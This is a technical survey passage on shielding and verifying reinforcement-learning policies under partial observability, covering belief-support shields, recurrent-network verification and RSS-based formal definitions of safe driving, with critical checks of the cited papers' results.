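To find winning supports without listing them all, they use a solver for logical constraints, a program that looks for an assignment of values that satisfies a list of conditions. In the basic version, one true-or-false variable for each observation and action states whether the policy may take that action after that observation, and one for each state records whether the policy can lead there. The conditions are that

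- the policy has at least one action for every observation;
- it can reach no state in AVOID;
- if it can reach a state and may take an action there, it can reach every possible successor;
- every state that it can reach has a rank, and some successor has a lower rank, down to the goal.

The last condition requires a path to the goal from every state the policy can reach. Any assignment that meets all four conditions describes a memoryless policy that satisfies the specification.

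Memoryless policies are often too weak. In an example that Junges and colleagues use, a mouse moves through a maze in which three corridors lead down from a passage along the top. The middle corridor ends at a piece of cheese, and the outer two end in traps. Halfway down, all three look the same. To reach the cheese from an outer corridor, the mouse has to go up, along the passage and down the middle corridor. No memoryless policy can do this, because the mouse has to go up the first time it makes the halfway observation and down the second time.

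The remedy is to build on policies already found. The solver first finds a memoryless policy for a mouse at either end of the top passage. The method then treats reaching either end as equivalent to reaching the cheese, so the solver only has to find a way there. From the outer corridors, the mouse can go up and then switch to the known policy. Repeating this process enlarges the winning region. Every region it produces is correct, but it can stop before finding all winning supports, so the method is sound but not complete.

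On twelve models with between 37 and 13,021 states, the method finished in 2 to 753 seconds on one core of a laptop. A standard model checker, applied directly to the supports, finished on only three of the twelve within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The number of states is a poor predictor of running time, as the model with 816 states took slightly longer than the one with 13,021.

Running the method to completion matters if the region will be used as a shield. In a task where a robot keeps its distance from patrols, the method took 10 seconds to find a policy for the starting position and a region of about 370,000 supports. After 167 seconds, the region had grown to about $10^{15}$ supports. Both regions are safe, but a shield built on the smaller one would block almost everything the robot could do.

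### Shielding a learning agent

A shield turns a winning region $W$ into a rule about actions. In support $B$ it allows only actions in

$$\nu(B) = \{\, a : \text{every support that can follow } B \text{ after } a \text{ lies in } W \,\}.$$

Carr and colleagues built this rule into the reinforcement learning training loop. After each observation, an estimator updates the support, the shield looks up the allowed actions, and the software masks all others so the agent cannot choose them. The agent learns from rewards as usual. Since the shield acts from the first episode, the guarantee covers training as well as deployment.

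The guarantee of reaching the goal is weaker than the guarantee of safety. In the corridor, a robot that waits forever obeys the shield but never reaches the dock. Carr and colleagues therefore require the agent to keep trying every allowed action in situations that recur. An agent that gives each allowed action a positive probability meets this condition and reaches the goal with probability one, though the theorem does not limit how long this takes.

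They tested shields on six grid worlds from the work of Junges and colleagues:

- *Refuel*: a rover crosses a grid with an obstacle on the diagonal and must not run out of energy.
- *Obstacle*: an agent walks through a maze of traps, unsure of its starting cell and of how far each move takes it.
- *Evade*: an agent with a short range of vision has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it.
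- *Avoid*: an agent crosses a grid that robots patrol at uncertain speeds.
- *Intercept*: an agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid.
- *Rocks*: an agent has to collect a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone.

The learning algorithms were DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of soft actor-critic, and REINFORCE, which is one of the oldest and simplest. The detailed counts of violations are for REINFORCE, averaged over the six worlds:

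| Setting | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Training lasted 5,000 episodes with at most one violation in each, so the unshielded agent failed in about 63% of them. The absence of violations with shielding matches the theorem's prediction and confirms that the software works. It is not independent evidence that shields would work elsewhere, because the shield's model had the same transitions as the simulated world.

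The effect on learning speed is an experimental result, since no theorem implies it. Rewards in these worlds are rare, and an agent that keeps crashing seldom finds one. In *Obstacle*, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so REINFORCE learned much faster there with the shield. The gain was small in *Evade*, where the shield seldom had to intervene. A random agent there reached the door in 8% of episodes with the shield and 1% without it.

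A shield can also reduce reward. In *Refuel*, the shielded rover sometimes has to turn back and recharge because its next move might strand it. When Carr and colleagues cut the episodes to about a dozen steps, the unshielded rover did better by taking the risk, while the shielded one did not arrive in time. This disadvantage faded as episodes grew longer.

In the removal experiments, Carr and colleagues trained the agent behind the shield for 1,000 episodes. They then either removed the shield at once or applied it with a probability that fell slowly to zero, so that the agent began to experience the penalties itself. Gradual removal worked far better. Their abstract states that agents "remain safe" after learning with a shield, but the 27 violations during training and the 5 afterwards contradict that claim if it is taken literally. The agent had learned to imitate the shield closely, which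 may be good enough where a failure is tolerable. However, the proof no longer applies without the shield, so a guarantee requires verifying the network itself.

### Whether the shield needs the model that learning was meant to replace

People use reinforcement learning largely because they have no accurate model of the surroundings. Building a shield requires only a model of which transitions are possible, because the shield and the support it takes as input depend on nothing else. In the corridor, the engineer has to know that "right" may fail and that it never moves the robot two cells, but not how often it fails. The agent still has to learn everything about probability and reward, including which allowed action gets it to the dock soonest.

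The list of transitions still has to be complete, as it does for tracking the support. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against failure remains valid if the list contains extra transitions, but a guarantee of reaching the goal requires the exact list.

Their theorems also assume that the observations possible in each state are known, which may be the harder condition to meet for a car. A neural detector can miss a pedestrian in almost any image, so the belief support never rules one out, and the shield would make the car pass every parked van as if someone were about to step out. The reply to the objection therefore holds for grid worlds with simple sensors but is much weaker for cars on a street.

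Another option is to learn the shield's model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range of plausible transition models from the agent's experience and computes a shield that is safe for all of them. The shield allows exactly the policies that are safe across that range, so it becomes less restrictive as the data improve. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the method assumes the agent observes the full state.

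### Splitting a large model

Model size is another obstacle. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a model into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each, and allow an action only if every part's shield allows it. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, where its analysis stops.

The corridor could be split into a left part (cells 1 to 3) and a right part (cells 4 and 5). From $\{2,3\}$ the left shield allows "right", since the worst outcome is the border cell 4. From $\{2,3,4\}$ the right shield blocks the move because the robot may be in cell 4. A single shield would give the same result.

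Stopping the analysis at the border can leave the robot with no safe action, although this doesn't happen in the corridor. Suppose the floor in cell 4 sloped so steeply that any action there could end in the hazard. The left shield, computed separately, would still let the robot into cell 4, where the right shield would have no safe action to allow. The paper's theorem that no allowed action leads into AVOID would still hold, but it wouldn't protect the robot. For the method to be safe in practice, the parts have to be cut where the robot can always turn back, or the analysis of one part has to use the results from another. The cuts in the experiments were made by hand, mostly into quadrants.

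The paper claims to handle environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier methods, but its results support a factor of about five when size is measured in states. The largest model given a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest solved in parts, among those whose size is reported, has 49,235. Agents with the split shield committed no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both groups succeeded in 95% after training. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the earlier study, so they are not a replication.

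### Deadlines and thresholds

Shields built on supports can guarantee only that an outcome has probability zero or one. Where some risk is acceptable, a deadline makes the problem decidable again. A bounded safe-reachability objective requires a policy to reach a goal state within $k$ steps, without failing first, with at least a given probability. *Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning* (2017) turns this into an ordinary reward problem. It makes failure and goal states permanent, so a run that enters one stays there, and gives a reward of 1 only if the run is in a goal state after step $k$. The expected reward then equals the probability of success.

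Suppose the dock is in cell 4 of the corridor and grips the robot on arrival, so the robot cannot slide into cell 5. Suppose also that "right" works 90% of the time. If the robot keeps going right, it needs two successes from cell 2 or one from cell 3. It docks within two steps with probability $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.90$, and within three with probability 0.986. This calculation uses probabilities that a support leaves out. Solver-based methods for such goals have to compute full beliefs for the same reason, as Junges and colleagues note of related work.

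Without a deadline, requiring the probability of staying safe to meet a threshold makes the problem undecidable again, so a method can only hope to succeed on the models that matter. Chakraborty and colleagues' program, CPLUS, combines a heuristic planner with a model checker. It queries the planner for actions after various histories and builds a small finite-state controller that chooses the same actions. The model checker then computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If this is too low, the model checker returns a set of failing runs. CPLUS looks for a point in these runs where the controller departs from the planner's choice, corrects the controller and checks it again.

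In their illustration, a robot has to move three cells to the right and then turn, or it leaves the grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the required safety is 0.7. The first controller has one node and always goes right. The model checker finds that four successful moves in a row take the robot off the grid with probability 0.656, so this controller fails. The second controller has four nodes, counts its moves and stays safe with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so it passes.

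Only the model checker decides whether a controller passes, so the planner's mistakes cannot produce a false proof, but they can keep CPLUS from finding a controller. The planner discounts rewards, and at the tests' discount factor of 0.95, a failure after 50 steps counts for only about 8% of an immediate one. CPLUS is certain to finish if the planner's choices amount to a finite-state policy that is safe by a sufficient margin.

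No tool did best on every task in the experiments. In one hallway task, the robot has to go right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, while PAYNT, a tool that tries out controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. Storm, which explores beliefs directly, solved the task in a second. But on randomly generated grids with holes, Storm found no useful policy, while PAYNT almost always found a one-node controller within about a hundredth of a second. CPLUS, at a threshold of 0.5, succeeded five times out of five on the smallest grids but never on the largest. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend running several tools side by side. Their program also slows down as the number of observations grows, since it has to consider each one separately. The models in their main comparison have at most 66 different observations, far fewer than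 a camera can produce.

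## Policies with recurrent memory

The model checkers of the previous section cannot analyse a recurrent network directly, because its memory vector can take infinitely many values. In the simplest kind of network, the memory vector $h_t$ and the action scores $y_t$ are

$$h_t = \sigma(W_z z_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t + c.$$

Here $z_t$ is the observation, the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ and $c$ are fixed by training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Old observations can influence the present action through $W_h h_{t-1}$. Gated networks (LSTMs and GRUs) add learned functions that control how much of the old memory the network keeps at each step.

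Suppose that the car is approaching the parked van and that braking is the only safe action at the current image $z$. Whether the network brakes also depends on the memory vector $h$ that it brings to this image. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the resulting question formally. Let $g(h,z)$ be a number computed from the action scores that is positive exactly when the policy avoids the unsafe action. The policy can fail at $z$ if

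$$g(h,z) \le 0 \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{H}^*,$$

where $\mathcal{H}^*$ contains the memory vectors that feasible histories leave behind. A history is feasible if the policy and its surroundings can actually produce it together.

Evaluating $g$ is easy, but finding $\mathcal{H}^*$ is not. With only three possible observations per step, 20 steps allow up to 3.5 billion histories. The set of feasible histories depends on both the policy and the street, because the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

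### Unrolling the network over time

The oldest general method, unrolling, makes one copy of the network for each time step and feeds the memory of each copy into the next. This produces an ordinary feedforward network that takes the whole sequence of observations at once, so existing verifiers can analyse it. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, credit the technique to Akintunde and colleagues. In one of their examples, a network has a single memory unit that starts at zero and follows $m_t = \max(0, m_{t-1} + x_t)$, with every input $x_t$ between −3 and 3. Checking whether the unit can reach 16 within five steps requires five copies of the network. The unit cannot reach 16, because it gains at most 3 per step and so cannot exceed 15.

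Unrolling loses no information, but the network soon becomes too large. Verifying a property over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)n$ neurons to a network with $n$ memory units, and in the worst case the verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a test by Jacoby and colleagues on a small speaker-recognition network, an unrolling tool had not finished a 180-step query after 24 hours. For a driving policy that processes ten images per second, 180 steps would cover only 18 seconds.

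Unrolling also covers every sequence of permitted inputs unless the analyst adds a model of the environment. For a driving policy, these sequences include many that could not occur on a real street, such as a pedestrian who appears and vanishes in alternate frames. If the policy fails only after such a sequence, the verifier reports a violation that cannot happen.

### Bounding the memory with an invariant

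An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In the example above, the memory before step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. This bound holds at $t = 1$, when the memory is zero. Each step adds at most 3, so the bound still holds at the next step. The verifier then needs only one copy of the network, with $t$ as an extra input and the memory restricted to the range the invariant allows. The size of the query no longer depends on the number of steps. The tool Jacoby and colleagues built on this idea solved the 180-step query in 2.5 seconds.

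The tool has to find the invariant first. It starts with a lower and an upper bound for each memory unit, both proportional to $t-1$, and uses the verifier to check whether a step preserves them. It loosens any bound that a step can break, and tightens the bounds if they hold but do not imply the property. A single unit needs only a one-dimensional search. When units feed into each other, loosening the bound on one can invalidate the proof for another, so the tool chooses all the bounds together by solving an optimisation problem.

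Jacoby and colleagues tried this on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, whose recurrent layers had two, four or eight memory units. They ran 2,850 queries, each checking whether changing the inputs by at most 0.01 could raise the second-best speaker's score to that of the best. The tool proved this impossible in 1,919 cases (67%) and reached no conclusion in the other 931, with a median time of 5.4 seconds over all queries. It generally proved fewer properties over longer runs, because the bounds widen at every step while the range of actual memory values usually does not. A driving policy that runs for an hour would have bounds far too wide to prove anything. The method also covers only plain recurrent networks, and Jacoby and colleagues leave gated ones to future work.

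### Combinations that no history produces

These invariants give each memory unit its own interval and record nothing about how the units vary together. Suppose that a policy has two memory units, where $p$ tracks recent detections of a pedestrian and $q$ tracks recent frames without one. With $d_t = 1$ if the detector fires and $d_t = 0$ if it doesn't, the updates are

$$p_t = \tfrac12 p_{t-1} + \tfrac12 d_t, \qquad q_t = \tfrac12 q_{t-1} + \tfrac12 (1 - d_t), \qquad p_0 = q_0 = \tfrac12.$$

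Every history keeps $p + q = 1$. If the policy brakes at the image in question whenever $p + q > 0.5$, it always brakes there, and no violation is possible.

After one frame, $p$ and $q$ are each either 0.25 or 0.75. Separate intervals allow both to be 0.25 at once, and the policy does not brake at the resulting sum of 0.5. After two frames, the intervals allow both to be 0.125, and the lowest sum falls to 0.25. The analysis therefore reports a danger that does not exist, and its error grows with every frame.

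Splitting the intervals into smaller pieces, the usual remedy for coarse bounds, doesn't help. However small the pieces are, at least one contains $(0.25, 0.25)$, and the policy would fail to brake with that memory. Even exact bounds on the network's output would include this failure, though no history leads to that memory vector.

A method that stored the relation $p + q = 1$ would avoid this false alarm. Polytopes, shapes with flat faces at any angle, can store linear relations like this one, and Jacoby and colleagues mention a method that uses them. However, the relations between units in a trained network are rarely so simple. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists recurrent policies as an open problem because the usual abstractions cannot distinguish feasible memory vectors from impossible ones.

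### Extracting a finite-state controller

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace the network's memory with a finite one. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) took the action probabilities from a trained network but designed the memory by hand, using rules that could, for example, move the controller to its next node whenever an observation repeated. A model checker then computed how well the controller did in a known POMDP. If the controller fell short of the requirement, the model checker identified the states responsible and a linear program improved the choices there. The improved policy then generated new training data for the network.

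Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, also took the controller's memory from the network. They inserted a small network that compresses the memory vector into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, so the controller has at most $3^B$ nodes. They then simulated runs, recorded which node followed which after each action and observation, and passed the controller to a model checker.

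When a controller fails, either it has too few nodes or the network has not learned the task. To find out which, the method measures how random the controller's actions are in the situations that caused the failure. Nearly random actions suggest that the network needs more training there, while wrong actions chosen with little randomness suggest that the controller needs more nodes. In one example, three states look the same and the policy must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability one third. Its choices are not random, so the method adds a node, and the resulting two-node controller, which alternates between up and down, meets the requirement.

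The new training data come from a teacher policy that sees the full state, which is a weakness under partial observability. At the parked van, the teacher brakes only if a pedestrian is there, so the network receives the same image with two different labels. The network can learn how often the teacher brakes, but it cannot learn to slow down until it can see more, because the teacher never needs to. The model checker would detect the resulting failures, but further rounds of the same training might not remove them.

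The largest model in the 2020 experiments has 160,000 states. For this model, about 2.3 hours of computation produced a nine-node controller that reached its target without hitting an obstacle with probability 0.98. The abstract's claim of results "within 2% of optimal benchmark values" holds for only some of the small models. In a maze with 23 states, the controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10% above a conventional solver's 12.04.

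Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to larger models. They train a recurrent policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and record its behaviour in sample runs. A second network, whose memory is a choice among a fixed number of nodes, then learns to select the same actions. Because the designer sets the number of nodes directly, it does not grow as $3^B$. Feeding every pair of node and observation through the second network yields the controller's tables. The following figures are probabilities of success, averaged over ten training runs with the extremes left out:

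| Model | States | Network, simulated | Three-node controller, exact | SAYNT, a solver without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

On a smaller model with 11,000 states, the conventional solver did clearly better than the controllers.

The exact figures apply to the controller, not to the network it imitates. An operator who wants the guarantee has to run the controller, which lowers the success rate by up to three percentage points in these models. The loss can be larger when one policy has to work in many environments. In a family of 7,056 related grid models, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues repeated the imitation without the restriction to finitely many nodes, the gap disappeared, so the limited memory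 had caused it.

Extraction needs only a record of what the policy does, so it should also work for transformers, which use attention over past observations instead of a memory vector. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem, partly because attention does not fit the assumptions of existing verifiers. The exact evaluation still requires a finite model, but that model can be large. Evade, for example, has about 158,000 different observations.

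### Estimating the share of unsafe memory vectors

Marzari and Marchesini keep the original network and instead ask what share of the feasible memory vectors makes the policy choose an unsafe action. They show that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Their argument fixes the observation and treats the memory vector as the input of a feedforward network. Earlier work had shown how to build a feedforward network whose output is positive exactly for the assignments that satisfy a given formula, so measuring the share of inputs with positive output amounts to counting those assignments. The problem is therefore hard even when every memory vector is feasible. Under standard assumptions, this rules out a fast method that computes the share exactly for all networks, but it does not rule out estimating it.

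Their method, RNN-ProVe, makes the estimate in four steps:

1. During training, it records pairs $(s, h)$ of the true state and the policy's memory vector. This requires a simulator that reveals the state, although the policy itself never sees it.
2. It trains a classifier on these data to predict whether a memory vector $h$ can occur in state $s$.
3. For a state of interest, it draws memory vectors at random from the whole memory space and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
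4. It runs the policy on each accepted vector, together with the observation that belongs to the state, and reports the share of unsafe actions.

The size of the sample comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent samples each either have a property or lack it, the measured share differs from the true share by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to take

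$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

RNN-ProVe applies the inequality twice, to the classifier's error rate on held-out examples and to the share of unsafe actions. The total margin is the measured error rate plus the two sampling margins.

Marzari and Marchesini give an example with a total margin of 5% and a confidence of 99.9%. The classifier errs on 1% of the held-out examples, which leaves 2% for each of the two sampling margins, and each estimate may fail with probability 0.0005. Each estimate therefore needs $\ln(4000)/(2 \times 0.02^2) \approx 10{,}368$ samples. The paper prints $\ln(2000)$, which would give 9,501, but its stated total of 10,362 is close to the correct figure.

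Estimating the share of rare violations takes far more samples. A margin of 0.01% at the same confidence requires about 415 million accepted vectors. If a sample contains no violations, a simpler calculation applies, and about 76,000 accepted vectors are enough to show with the same confidence that the share is below 0.01%. Neither figure accounts for the classifier's error, which would have to be smaller than 0.01%.

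### Results on grid worlds

The main experiments use grids in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells, and the agent sees only the cells next to its own. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies for each grid and checked whether they would step into an obstacle. For comparison, they adapted a bound-propagation method to compute the share of unsafe vectors without sampling, and they also sampled the memory space without the classifier. RNN-ProVe and the unfiltered method each drew a million vectors:

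| Grid | Memory units | Baseline without sampling | RNN-ProVe, with stated margin | Unfiltered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16×16 | 12 | no result in 45 min | 0.79% ± 2.61 in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

Unfiltered sampling yields far more reported violations, which confirms that impossible memory vectors cause false alarms in practice. RNN-ProVe is fast, but its runtime of a few hundredths of a second cannot include training the classifier.

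Only the smallest grid tests the classifier's accuracy, because there Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which vectors were feasible. The baseline gave 1.44% with the exact answer and 1.43% with the classifier. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement between 13.01% and 13.37% shows that the sampling works but does not test the classifier. On the 16×16 grid, the error margin is more than three times the estimate, so the true share could be zero or above 3%.

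In another experiment, two agents with 16 or 32 memory units each must push a box together. An agent violates the requirement if it stands in front of the box and doesn't push. The estimates for the worse of the two agents were 1.18% on a 10×10 grid and 1.73% on a 20×20 grid, again smaller than their margins. The team fails if either agent fails, so its failure share could be up to twice that of the worse agent. On the smaller grid, ten times as many draws yielded only twice as many accepted vectors (41,061 instead of 20,320), although independent draws from a fixed space should yield about ten times as many. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, so the margins for this task are doubtful.

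The grid task is also an easy test of partial observability. The agent can see an obstacle in any cell it is about to enter, so a policy without memory could avoid every collision. The violations show that certain memory vectors make the network fail to avoid a visible obstacle. Nobody has tried the method on a hazard that the policy has to remember, such as a pedestrian who has walked behind a van.

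### Gaps in the guarantee

The theorem behind RNN-ProVe bounds the error in the violation rate over the whole memory space, but the table reports the rate among the vectors the classifier accepted. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of the million draws, and about 1,810 of these led to a violation. That is 1.42% of the accepted vectors but only 0.18% of the whole memory space. The two rates differ by more than the stated margin of one percentage point, and on the 8×8 grid they differ by about twelve points.

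The estimate can keep the same denominator if its margin of error is widened. A classifier that misjudges 0.5% of the whole memory space may misjudge the equivalent of 4% of the accepted part, because the accepted part is about eight times smaller. On the 4×4 grid, the margin then rises from 1.0 to about 4.5 points, so the estimate of 1.42% is no longer distinguishable from zero. On the 8×8 grid, it rises to about 5.3 points, and the finding of a substantial share of violations still holds. Even these margins assume that the classifier errs as often on random draws as on the held-out examples.

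Calling the accepted vectors "feasible" is also generous. In a grid with finitely many actions and observations, runs of limited length produce only finitely many memory vectors, so a uniform random draw has almost no chance of hitting one. Yet the classifier accepted between 11% and 13% of such draws on the three grids. Almost all of the accepted vectors must therefore only resemble real ones, and some may be combinations that no history produces.

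The opposite error is more dangerous. If the agent never met a certain situation during training, the recordings contain no memory vectors from it, and the classifier may reject every vector that situation would produce. The held-out examples come from the same recordings, so testing on them can't reveal the omission. Marzari and Marchesini rely on random exploration to cover enough histories and acknowledge that their guarantee depends on this coverage. The network's weights also change during training, so the finished policy may turn an old history into a different vector from the one recorded. Replaying the recorded histories through the finished network would correct this but would not supply the missing histories.

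The share of memory vectors that lead to an unsafe action can differ greatly from the probability of crashing, because the method gives every accepted vector the same weight, however often it occurs. Marzari and Marchesini equate the two in places. Suppose that 1% of the accepted vectors make a car drive on when it should brake. If these vectors form whenever the car drives at dusk, and a quarter of journeys take place at dusk, the policy may fail at this van on a quarter of its journeys. If they form only after a sequence of events that happens once in a million journeys, it almost never fails there. The share also describes a single decision in a chosen state and does not account for how likely the policy is to reach that state.

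The simulator that supplies the recordings can estimate the crash probability directly, without a classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, 9,501 independent runs of the finished policy are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points with 99.9% confidence. Sampling memory vectors is more useful for finding weaknesses that ordinary runs seldom expose. On the 8×8 grid, for example, it identified the cells near obstacles where the policies were most sensitive to their memory. An engineer can then search for a real history that leads to one of the unsafe vectors. Finding such a history would prove that the policy can fail.

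## What counts as safe in driving

The failure set in a grid world is a list of cells, but for a car, someone first has to turn "drive safely" into sets of states and logical formulas. This requires deciding which risks the car must prevent and which it may leave to other drivers. A dangerous policy can pass verification if the definition of safety is too weak.

### Collisions, road edges and speed limits

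A collision is an overlap of occupied areas. Let $\mathrm{occ}(x)$ be the ground that the car covers in state $x$, and $O_t$ the ground that other road users and obstacles may cover at time $t$. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, define the forbidden states as

$$F_t = \{\, x : \mathrm{occ}(x) \cap O_t \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

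Uncertain observations enlarge $O_t$. If the sensors place a cyclist somewhere between 22.5 and 25 m ahead, $O_t$ contains the ground she would occupy at every position in that range.

Staying on the road means $\mathrm{occ}(x) \subseteq D$, where $D$ is the drivable area. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a lane as all points within half a lane's width of its centre line, and $D$ can be a union of such lanes. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.8 m to spare on each side, or 0.6 m if its position estimate may be off by 0.2 m.

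A speed limit is even simpler because it caps only one state variable. If the car's speed estimate is a range, the top of the range must be within the limit. A blocked view can require a speed below the posted limit, as a later section describes.

### Safe following distance

A car 5 m behind another at motorway speed is not yet in a forbidden state, but it soon will be if the front car brakes hard. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a gap is safe if the cars would not touch even in a defined worst case. In that case, the front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, while the rear car accelerates at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops.

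With speeds $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the front car covers $v_f^2 / 2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ before it stops. The rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2$ while responding and reaches the speed $v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}}$, from which it then brakes. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ .$$

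Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 = 40.375 \text{ m}.$$

If the sensors give the front car's speed only to within 1 m/s, it may be doing 19 m/s and stop sooner. The last term falls to 22.56 m, and the safe distance rises to 42.8 m. A car that ignored this error and kept 40.4 m could, in the worst case, hit the stationary front car at about 4.4 m/s. Other changes to the assumptions matter more:

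| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car's speed known to within 1 m/s | 42.8 m |
| Rear car's own speed known to within 1 m/s | 46.3 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The last row shows why the model needs a limit on how hard the front car can brake, although the rear car cannot know the true limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such limits, because a cautious value slows traffic, and the proof fails if a car brakes harder than an optimistic value assumes.

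*Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation. The formula above comes from a later version of the paper and agrees with the two stopping distances, but its proof assumes that $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is smaller than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for one second before braking at 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero. Yet the rear car gains 4 m on the front car before it slows to the front car's speed. A designer who assumes strong brakes for an automated car and weak ones for the car ahead therefore needs a different formula.

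Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous once the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, and the rear car must then respond as the definition assumes. Since the gap was safe just before, this response ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion, to confirm that no collisions occur along a lane. Cars side by side also need a lateral distance, and RSS defines a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short.

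### Right of way

Where two routes cross, RSS requires the car without priority to stop outside the other route, even if it accelerates for its response time before braking. At 10 m/s, with the values above, it must start that response at least 20.4 m before the crossing. The car with priority may drive normally, but it must not drive into a car already stuck in the junction, even on a green light. If a car's route is unknown, the others must respond properly to every route it might take.

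Pedestrians have priority on residential streets, and drivers must allow for a standing pedestrian setting off in any direction. A pedestrian who accelerates at 2 m/s² for a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at the same rate covers 0.5 m, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give about 15 m "using the same parameters", but the same formula gives about 5 m, so it is worth recomputing the paper's examples before building a verifier from it.

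### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic rules often concern sequences of events, which temporal logic can express. Lin and colleagues use a version for runs of finite length. In it, $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step up to the horizon, and $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ that it holds at some step. For the car $e$ and any other vehicle $o$, one way to write the safe-distance rule in full is

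$$\mathbf{G}\Big( \mathrm{SameLane}(e,o) \wedge \mathrm{Ahead}(o,e) \wedge \neg \mathrm{CutIn}(o) \;\rightarrow\; g(e,o) \ge d_{\min}(v_e, v_o) \Big).$$

Here $g(e,o)$ is the gap between the bumpers, $d_{\min}$ is the RSS distance, and $\mathrm{CutIn}(o)$ is true for three seconds after $o$ enters the lane. Without the cut-in exemption, any driver could make the car violate the rule by pulling in front of it.

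Suppose that both vehicles stay in the same lane at 20 m/s and the gap at three successive steps is 45, 42 and 39 m. The formula is false because the last gap is less than the required 40.4 m. If the front vehicle may be doing 19 m/s, compliance is already uncertain at the second step, since 42 m is less than the 42.8 m required at that speed. If the front vehicle entered the lane one second ago, the run satisfies the rule. The verifier's state must therefore include the time since each vehicle entered the lane. The rule then becomes an ordinary failure set, the states in which the condition inside $\mathbf{G}$ is false.

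A rule with $\mathbf{F}$, such as "a car that enters the junction must eventually leave it", cannot be written as a set of forbidden positions, because a car that stays in the junction forever breaks the rule without entering a forbidden position.

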